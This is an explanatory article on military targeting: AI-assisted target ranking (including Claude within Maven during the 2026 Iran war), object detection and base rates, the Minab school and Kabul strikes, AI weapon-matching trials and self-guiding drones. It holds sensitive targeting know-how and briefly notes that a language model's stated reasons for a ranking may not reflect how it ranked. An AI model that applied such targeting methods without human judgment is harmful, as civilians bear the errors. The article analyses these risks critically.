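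Other parts of the process are harder to automate. The Army has analysts judge how reliable a source is before they compare its report with the standards, and in some situations it requires positive identification before anyone can approve an attack. A recent report with an accurate location can still misidentify the object. If a sensor mistakes one of the sawmill's lorries for a launcher and reports it two minutes later with an error of 20 metres, the report meets the accuracy and age standards for both weapons. Those standards also don't measure whether the attack would be lawful.

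### How software proposes and ranks targets

Software has three main uses in the decide function: it proposes targets by searching intelligence for things that fit the commander's priorities, ranks them, and records where each piece of information came from, how old it is and who approved the target.

Ranking can be as simple as adding up scores. The Army's manual includes a scoring table called CARVER, after its six criteria: criticality, accessibility, recuperability (how quickly the enemy could repair or replace the target), vulnerability, effect and recognizability. In a smaller, invented example, the staff scores targets from 1 to 5 on the danger they pose to the crossing and on how easy they are to find. The rocket battery gets 5 and 2, and a fuel depot gets 3 and 5. With equal weights, the depot comes first, by 8 points to 7. If danger counts double, the battery comes first, by 12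 to 11. The computer adds correctly both times, but the order depends on the weight a person chose.

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can rank targets without such a table. It can read reports in ordinary prose and return an ordered list with a reason for each entry. This saves the staff from scoring every target by hand, but the commander has no fixed weights to approve in advance, and the model's stated reasons are not always the ones that produced its ranking. An officer may need to check each list the model produces, rather than checking a scoring table once and relying on it afterwards.

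The US war with Iran in 2026 brought the first detailed public accounts of such models in targeting. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used Anthropic's model Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with the company. The model ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

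Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described other uses of Maven in a talk at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Stanley said that forces also used it to identify the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and to generate courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. In D3A, these are entries in the attack guidance and synchronization matrices, so the software was drafting parts of several products, not only the target list.

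These accounts do not make clear how officers and the model divided the work. "Target identification" could mean finding new targets or sorting old ones on file, and a count of suggestions does not show how many of them officers accepted. Stanley was also speaking at the supplier's event. The reports are good evidence that a language model helped propose and rank targets, but weaker evidence of how much its rankings changed what the force attacked.

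Developers want to go further with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal by themselves. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, along with continuing concerns about how much power software agents have and who governs them. The tool is meant to produce options within seconds, but checking the intelligence behind an option can take much longer, and producing options faster does not update old data.

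Some considerations are also hard to score. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need, or make local people stop giving the force intelligence. Summers argues that no fixed rule resolves the policy question, and wants allied governments to agree which judgments should remain human before they fully integrate AI systems. A staff could add political consequences to its scoring table, but someone would still have to judge them, and the right score might change from day to day.

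### The strike on the school in Minab

The Army lists what can go wrong if a staff does the decide function badly: the enemy stops the friendly force from reaching its objectives, the plan relies on weapons that are out of range, ammunition goes to waste, and subordinate units lack what they need. The list omits harm to civilians, which other parts of the doctrine cover.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. American accounts of the death toll range from over 150, in a July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), to about 180, in Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

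Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon investigation pointed to the United States. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, and reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. The military then opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026).

The error was in how the building was classified. It had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed that the nearby watchtowers had gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets,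 still labelled the building a military target when the data went to Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. The label was at least nine years out of date. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites a Reuters report that the school could be found by searching Iranian business listings.

According to Kaine's letter, the school was on preselected lists of "verified" targets, so the decisive error came before the war began. A check on dwell time could not have caught it, because dwell time is used to judge whether a target has probably moved, and buildings don't move. In Minab, the building's function had changed, and doctrine defines a target by its function. For fixed targets, a staff needs a separate limit on how long it may rely on a description before someone checks the target again.

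The Pentagon's software apparently had such a check. In July, three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen later wrote in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. Two of the sources said this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

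According to another account, a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but it went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. Kaine's letter dates the analyst's concern to 2019. An alert that a record is old means only that the building might have changed, whereas the note was about this particular site. The two accounts are compatible, since commanders may have overridden the general warning without ever seeing the specific one. If so, either connecting the systems or refusing to approve unverified targets might have saved the school.

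AI was initially suspected, partly because Claude and Maven had received so much publicity at the start of the war. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people instead. Semafor explained that the military mostly uses AI to help identify unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab was a fixed site it already knew about. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive role in selecting the school. In April, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compared the strike to two earlier American ones in Afghanistan: a 2015 attack on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 attack on misidentified individuals that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

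The history of the data supports this view, since an old label on a list drawn up before the war can explain the strike without any error by a language model. Software could still have played a smaller part, by moving the building up the list or passing on the old label without its date. Ranking software also makes it easier to use a long list quickly. The accounts that clear AI of blame date from the first months after the strike and rely heavily on anonymous sources and early analysis. Without the full investigation, the public cannot tell how the school's entry got from the database to the first day's strikes.

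The government's investigation has been slow. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end", but in July some two dozen Democratic senators were still demanding the findings. A US official told Cohen that the delay came from having to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted that a report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November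 midterm elections.

An intelligence review normally follows a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had asked the DIA to carry out the last and most detailed stage, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other sources. One of Cohen's sources said that this review could have run alongside the independent investigation, while a US official said that the investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. If other entries in the database were as old as the one for the school, those commanders were choosing targets from them without knowing what had gone wrong in Minab.

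Better software could help find such entries, for example by comparing old target records with recent images and public listings. But the alerts that CNN's sources described were only warnings, which a commander in a hurry could ignore. A system could instead block a target until someone had re-verified it. The armed forces would then have to decide, before a war starts, who may override the block and for what reasons.

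## Detect: finding, identifying and tracking the target

In the detect function, a force searches for the targets on the commander's list, confirms what each object is, and tracks its location until the attack. Software now does much of the first search through drone and satellite imagery. Because real targets are rare among the objects in those images, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Finding an object also doesn't establish what it is or who is using it. In Kabul in August 2021, American analysts watched a car for eight hours and still misjudged who was using it.

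### From a priority to a target report

The operations officer directs the search and the collection manager assigns the sensors, following the plans the staff made in the decide function. Some sensors give a usable location almost at once. A weapon-locating radar, for example, tracks a rocket in flight and calculates where it came from. Other sensors produce raw data that analysts have to process, and the U.S. Army uses the commander's priorities to decide what they process first.

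In the river-crossing example, suppose the artillery brigade's radar detects rockets at 21:00. It calculates that they came from the woods near one of the five clearings, with a location error of 400 metres. The report reaches the division at 21:10. Under the selection standards, a ten-minute-old report with that error makes the battery a target for attack aircraft but only a suspected target for cannon artillery, whose limit for location error is 150 metres.

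Nobody has seen the launchers yet. A circle with a radius of 400 metres covers half a square kilometre, and the village sawmill's lorries collect timber in these woods. The staff therefore needs positive identification, which the Army defines as confirming that what a sensor has found is a high-payoff target. The radar cannot show which vehicle fired, so the collection manager cues a second sensor, using the first report to decide where to point it. A drone leaves another clearing and flies to this one.

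Cueing takes time. If the drone arrives at 21:18, it is 18 minutes behind the radar. With a dwell time of 30 minutes, the chance that the battery is still there has fallen to 40%. In this case it is still there, and the drone's camera shows four launchers and locates them to within 30 metres, so cannon artillery can now target the battery as well.

A mobile target also needs tracking. The drone's sighting is a new report, so it stays recent enough under the selection standards until 21:48, but the launchers arrived before 21:00 and should leave by 21:30. The Army wants sensors to follow a target that meets the standards until the force attacks it. That keeps the drone over this clearing and leaves another clearing unwatched. The Army acknowledges that continuous surveillance is often impossible in large-scale ground combat.

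Both reports go first to the field artillery intelligence officer, who should sit with the intelligence staff. This officer checks whether the object is on the high-payoff target list, how high it ranks, and whether the report meets the selection standards. If the identification is too uncertain, the staff cues another sensor. Otherwise the report goes to the fires staff. The report must contain at least eleven items, shown here with invented entries.

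| Required item | Radar report | Drone report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting agency | Artillery brigade | Drone unit |
| Sensor type | Weapon-locating radar | Infrared camera |
| Time of report | 21:10 | 21:20 |
| Time of detection | 21:00 | 21:18 |
| Target description | Rocket launchers | Truck-mounted rocket launchers |
| Posture | Unknown | In the open |
| Activity | Firing | Reloading |
| Size | Unknown | Four vehicles |
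| Location | Map coordinates | Map coordinates |
| Location error | 400 m | 30 m |
| Dwell time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The list includes a margin of error for the target's location but no measure of confidence in its description, so an analyst who is 70% sure that the vehicles are launchers could file an identical report to one who is 99% sure. A unit can add a confidence level, and it probably should if software made the first identification.

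### How software searches and combines data

Armed forces collect far more imagery than people can look at. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled leaving "a lot of information on the floor" for lack of analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its 2022 imagery.

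Object detection reduces this work. Developers train a model on images in which people have marked and named the objects. Given a new image, the model draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score. The user sets the minimum score that counts as a detection. Lowering it catches more of the launchers but also flags more lorries. A related technique, anomaly detection, flags changes between images, such as new trucks at a disused building. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer built around a fictional strike, warns that such software may have difficulty distinguishing a threat from ordinary change.

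In video, software must also track objects from one frame to the next. A detector that examines each frame separately may find a person in one frame, miss them in the next and find them again in the third. Tracking software links these detections into one path by predicting where the object should appear next. The link can break when a car drives under trees, or jump to another car when two similar ones pass each other. Analysts may then follow the wrong vehicle even if the software has labelled every vehicle correctly.

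Data fusion combines different kinds of evidence about the same object, such as a radar track, a photograph and a radio signal. In 2024 Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at its start, said that analysts had previously spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. According to CSIS, large language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

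Fusion matters most for identifying people. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, said that telling combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data (Defense One, 2025). A camera can show a man carrying a long object, but analysts may need other evidence to tell whether it is a rifle or a tool. More layers help only if they concern the same man, and a hostile phone call from a house is weak evidence about a visitor standing outside it.

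### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 are rocket launchers. It detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That makes 45 correct alarms and about 100 false ones from the other 9,950 objects, so only 31% of the alarms are correct.

In general, let *p* be the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), *s* the share of real targets the detector catches, and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

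*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.005, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, about 31% of alarms are real targets. The detector is still useful, because the staff has about 145 objects to check instead of 10,000. An alarm this reliable can justify sending a drone to look at the object, but it is weak grounds for firing.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the object is a launcher by *s*/*f*, which is 90 here. The odds start at 1 to 199, rise to 90 to 199 after one alarm, and reach 8,100 to 199 after a second, a probability of about 98%. However, the second check also misses four or five launchers that the first detected.

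| Search method | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| Two detectors that share a fifth of their false alarms | 40 | 21 | 66% |
| Two detectors with identical errors | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| One detector, used only in likely places | 36 | 2 | 96% |

If a lorry under a tarpaulin looks like a launcher to one camera, it may look like one to a second camera too. When both sensors make exactly the same errors, the gain from adding the second disappears. If they share even a fifth of their false alarms, the 98% falls to 66%. Sensors that measure different things, such as a camera and a radio receiver, are less likely to share errors. A person who checks the software's output can also share its errors, either because the picture is ambiguous or because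 the software's label has influenced the person's judgment (automation bias).

The last row of the table shows what the decide function contributes. If the staff's terrain study narrows the search to places that hold 200 objects, 40 of them launchers, the same detector raises 36 correct alarms and one or two false ones, so about 96% of its alarms are right. But the force never searches the places that hold the other ten launchers, and if the terrain study is wrong, those places may hold many more.

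### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's Project Maven brought these techniques into American operations. Its computer-vision models find objects, and the Maven Smart System displays those detections with other intelligence on one map. Detected objects appear in yellow boxes, and an analyst can accept or correct their labels.

Much of the public history comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, says a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, was impressed and approved the project in April 2017.

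The first models reached special operations forces in Somalia that December and worked badly. They labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the boxes flickered on and off because the software processed each frame separately. Analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent a specialist to help them adjust it, and during a live raid a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. But more than half of the detections in this period were wrong.

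Google supplied some of Project Maven's early algorithms. Its employees protested when they learned of the work in 2018, and the company let the contract end in 2019. Palantir, which had joined the project in 2018, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020 and used it to help Ukraine in 2022. The corps passed the Ukrainians possible targets, which it called "points of interest", sending 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

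The NGA took over the imagery side in January 2023. According to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*, the Pentagon disclosed in February 2024 that it had used AI to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. During the war with Iran, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated under oath that US forces had used AI to attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours. His statement does not show how many of those targets AI found.

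On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, and moved its oversight to Stanley's office. Every regional combatant command was using Maven by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users, but did so by applying Palantir's claimed growth rate to a count from May 2025.

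### How accurate Maven is

Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures cited by The Kyiv Independent.

Manson's book also reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after the system arrived there, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, the half square kilometre around the radar's estimate in the river-crossing example would contain about five false detections.

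The book also reports that, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view. The team later ran the same video through Maven, which detected him in less than a second. One clip cannot establish an average, but it shows an advantage of software, which can examine the whole picture at once and doesn't get tired.

The 70% success rate does not account for false alarms, and the figure of ten false detections per square kilometre leaves out the targets that the models missed. Calculating how far to trust an alarm requires both measures, along with how common targets are in the area. The drop in the Philippines also means that a test in one country is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. MeriTalk reported that the NGA has introduced formal criteria for evaluating its models and accredited two of them, including one from Maven.

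Officials publish figures for speed more often than for accuracy. Whitworth said that in one exercise the time from sensing a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since then "by all accounts", but gives no error rate. The older accuracy figures therefore probably understate the current models' accuracy, by an unknown amount.

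### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The American military has also misidentified people without using Maven. During the withdrawal from Afghanistan, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city, killing three men and seven children, all civilians. One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organization, as JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reported. The Pentagon defended the strike for weeks before calling it a "tragic mistake" and acknowledging that it had killed no members of Islamic State, according to Michigan Public (2021).

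The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The Intercept (2021) reported that the errors built up over the eight hours the military watched Ahmadi from the air.

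Said did not think the original intelligence was wrong. He told reporters that the failure was probably in linking it to "that house, and that car", Janes reported. This was a failure of positive identification, because the cameras tracked the car correctly but the people watching were wrong about who was driving it.

The base-rate arithmetic helps explain how eight hours of watching can fail to correct such a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sound tip fits 1,000 cars in a city, and that a certain kind of stop is ten times as likely for the attacker's car as for any other. Three independent stops of that kind would multiply the odds that this is the right car by 1,000, but raise the probability to only about 50%. If observers interpret ordinary errands as suspicious because they already believe they have found the attacker, the stops are no longer independent evidence,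 and a longer watch may only make them more confident.

Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed it in time to stop the strike. In the review, Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. The procedures to reduce confirmation bias could restore some independence, for example by requiring someone outside the team to argue that the target was innocent.

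Said also warned against drawing general conclusions from a "very unique" strike, carried out in a hurry and under threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that the strike raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The public has little evidence with which to judge who is right. Said's full report is classified, and according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), Central Command released only 66 redacted pages of its own unfinished investigation after a lawsuit.

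One member of the Maven team later argued that the ten victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner, and blamed the delay on Google's resistance. The claim is plausible for the children, because Maven did better than the analyst at detecting a small person in video in the shepherd test, and two minutes might have been long enough for someone to act on a warning. The claim is much weaker for Ahmadi. An object detector would have correctly labelled the Corolla as a car and him as a person, but those labels would not have shown whether he was a threat. Fusion software might have linked him to his employer, if it held that record, or it might have strengthened the false link to the house.

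During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software improved detection but people still misidentified the men, who were hit because the software had found them.

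These two cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, and the broader record is also hard to interpret. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and civilian deaths can also rise because a force attacks more often or under looser rules. A fair test would give the same recordings and time limit to analysts, software, and analysts using software, then check their results against known answers. It would score detection and identification separately, and count how often the software and the analysts made the same mistake.

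## Deliver: choosing the weapon, approving the strike and carrying it out

In the deliver function, a force decides how to attack a target it has found, confirms that the attack is still allowed, and carries it out. A commander has often approved the main choices hours or days earlier, so an officer on duty can order the strike without asking again. Software can now propose a weapon in seconds, and some weapons complete the attack without further human input. People do not always realise that they are taking the last human step before a weapon fires. In Iraq in 2003, an American officer ordered missile launchers to be made ready, and one of them fired and killed a US Navy pilot.

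### The choices behind a strike

The U.S. Army divides the choices into tactical and technical ones. The tactical choices are when to attack, what effect to seek, which capability to use and how much risk to civilians to accept. The technical choices are the number and type of munitions, how long the effect should last, and which unit will act.

For the rocket battery in the river-crossing example, the attack guidance matrix already settles most of the tactical choices, including the weapon (cannon artillery) and the ban on shelling within 500 metres of the village. The staff still has to decide how many shells to fire, what type to use and which guns to fire them from.

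Staffs answer these questions by weaponeering, or working out the specific means needed to produce the desired effect on a given target. Analysts consider how accurately the weapon arrives, how often it fails, how it causes damage and what the enemy might do to defeat it. They then estimate the likely result, for example that a certain number of shells has a 75% chance of disabling three launchers (an invented figure). The Army has a program that does these calculations for lethal munitions. Analysts follow the order of the high-payoff target list because there may be too little time to work through every target.

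The collateral damage estimate predicts the harm to civilians and civilian objects, to help the commander comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the expected harm is too great, the staff can look for a smaller munition, a different direction of attack or a time when fewer civilians are nearby. The Army also expects staffs to reduce the risk to livestock, the environment and civil aircraft. It does not yet have a formal method for estimating the side effects of nonlethal actions, such as jamming that also disables an ambulance service's radios, so units follow their own procedures.

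A collateral damage estimate covers only the people the staff knows about. In the 2021 Kabul strike, nobody noticed the children in time, and an estimate that left them out would have been too low however well analysts had modelled the missile's effects. Even with an estimate, the commander still has to judge whether a strike is proportionate.

### Who may approve the strike

The rules for an operation usually set who can approve a strike according to how much civilian harm it is expected to cause. In a hypothetical example, the duty officer in a division's fires cell may approve strikes with no expected civilian casualties. If any are expected, the division commander must approve the strike, or the joint force commander if the estimate exceeds a set limit. The Secretary of Defense or the President reviews the most sensitive targets.

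A higher commander has more advisers and a wider view of the political consequences, but referring a decision upwards takes time. If the launchers will leave in ten minutes and the higher headquarters needs twenty, referring the strike means the battery will escape. The staff therefore has a reason to lower its estimate of civilian harm so that it can avoid referral. This protects civilians if the staff picks a smaller weapon or waits for a road to clear, but not if it only chooses more favourable assumptions.

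Attack guidance works as approval in advance. Once the commander has approved the attack guidance matrix, the staff sends it to the people who manage the weapons. The operations officer can use the operation order to name the unit that will attack before anyone has found the target. When a report meets the target selection standards, the fires staff looks up that type of target in the matrix and follows the entry.

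The same matrix applies to unexpected targets. For these, the staff first decides whether and when to attack, based on the target's importance relative to others in the queue, the danger it poses and how long it will stay in place. If the staff decides to wait, it keeps tracking the target. If the unit's own weapons cannot carry out the attack, the staff passes the target to a higher headquarters.

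Someone has to make a new decision when the situation no longer fits the guidance. The Army notes that staffs have more time but less information when they write the guidance than they do during the operation, when they may also have fewer weapons. An officer who departs from the guidance has to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of acting at once.

In the example, the drone's report reaches the fires staff at 21:22, and the launchers should leave by 21:30. The clearing is 1.5 kilometres from the village, so the 500-metre limit does not apply. The duty officer may order the attack without waking the division commander if four things are still true:

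- *The weapon is available.* One of the brigade's gun batteries is on the move, but another is in position, within range and has the right shells. Attack helicopters, the alternative in the matrix, could not arrive before 21:30.
- *The estimate is acceptable.* The first estimate assumed that the woods were empty. At 21:23 the drone's camera shows a sawmill lorry on the forest track, 150 metres from the launchers. With the lorry there, the decision would go to the division commander. The duty officer waits, and by 21:25 the lorry has left the danger area.
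- *The officer holds the authority.* The commander delegated strikes with no expected civilian casualties and has not withdrawn that permission, and the rules of engagement have not changed.
- *The identification is current.* The drone has kept all four launchers in view since 21:18. If it had lost them behind trees, someone would have to identify them again, because the sawmill's lorries are about the same size.

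At 21:26 all four conditions hold, and the duty officer orders the guns to fire. A computer could have checked the range, the ammunition and the distance to the village faster than any person. The lorry mattered just as much, but it affected the decision only because someone watching the video noticed it.

### Software that matches weapons to targets

Choosing a weapon becomes harder when there are many targets and few weapons. With five targets and five weapons, there are 120 ways to assign one weapon to each target. With ten of each, there are more than 3.6 million.

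Giving the best weapon to the most important target can be a poor choice overall. In an invented example, artillery has an 80% chance of success against the rocket battery and 70% against a fuel depot, while aircraft have a 70% chance against the battery and 20% against the depot. Using artillery on the battery and aircraft on the depot produces one success on average (0.8 + 0.2). Swapping the targets produces 1.4 (0.7 + 0.7), which is better unless the battery is worth more than five times as much as the depot. Software can search the combinations, but a person has to supply the relative value of the targets.

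The US Air Force has been testing such software in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get two weeks to build a tool for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other weapons during a fight, and work beside them as they build it. In the first experiment, in 2025, the battle managers went through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force reported that they planned seven times as fast with the software and made no more mistakes. Because the software run came second, practice may explain part of the gain.

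In July 2025, the US Air Force's DASH-2 wargame tested software that helps choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target, one of 52 decisions into which the service divides command and control. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), six companies and a team of Air Force engineers ran their code in 45-minute simulations. When an order to deal with a target appeared, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it. One participant said the task took about ten minutes without AI. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), gives the software's time as under ten seconds and describes its accuracy as "on par with human performance".

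Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, a rate that would leave about 90 unworkable options in every 300. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the rate to more than 90%. The overall rate does not show how many of the top few options work, and a busy battle manager will mostly look at those.

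Major General Robert Claude gave a less favourable account that September, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). AI tools had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff had produced three in about 16 minutes, making the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI plans were unworkable because of subtle errors that take expertise to catch, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to improve, but said that people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

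The two accounts are compatible, because software that produces 30 times as many options as people do, with the same error rate, also produces 30 times as many bad options.

The DASH-3 test in September 2025 required complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) called these results a stark contrast with the earlier tests.

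The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. The simulation also did not fully include weather, and the organisers introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Claude had given weather as an example of what the software got wrong in DASH-2, and the 97% does not show that developers have solved that problem. Henley, who works in the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved, does not give the number of plans or define "viable". The gap is still wide, but the human staff got half their plans wrong in the simulation, so doing better than them is a weak standard for the software.

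An experiment in May 2026, called MASH, joined three tools from different companies: one identified possible targets, one matched weapons to them and one generated courses of action. A battle manager said his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The week's practice may have contributed to the improvement, and analysis of the data was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) appeared. Joining tools can also compound their errors. If each of the three were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the final result would be right about 91% of the time.

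Ohlund noted in the same report that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber action and can only prepare the option for a general. The software can therefore offer the best match for a target to someone who isn't authorized to use it. The next experiment, in July 2026, included mid-scenario changes to the rules of engagement, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is a useful test of whether software keeps track of what its users are allowed to do, but Henley gives no scores.

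### Weapons that finish the attack themselves

Weapons differ in how much they determine without human input after the order to attack. The table shows the last human act that each type needs before it can hit something. An operator may still be able to stop some of these weapons after that act.

| Type of weapon | What people decide | What the weapon does alone | Last human act needed |
|---|---|---|---|
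| Homes on a chosen target | Which object to attack | Follows the object and steers into it | Marking the target and releasing the weapon |
| Searches an area for a class of target | Where to search and for what | Finds an object that fits and attacks it | Launching the weapon, or handing over control |
| Missile defence, semi-automatic | Whether to fire at each object | Detects and classifies objects, guides the interceptor | Authorising the shot |
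| Missile defence, automatic | When to turn on automatic fire | Detects, classifies and fires | Enabling automatic fire |

Many Ukrainian drones now home in on a chosen target. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between the pilot and the drone near the end of the flight. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026), citing Forces News, reports that drones can lock on to a vehicle or a person and guide themselves over the last several hundred metres. According to Trench Art, short-range drones began to use this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

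A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so little time passes between the pilot's choice and the impact. But if jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian comes into view.

Pilots disagree about how well the guidance works. One told Reuters that he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank about 20 kilometres away without it, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. Another told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles moving over rough ground. These individual impressions do not establish a hit rate.

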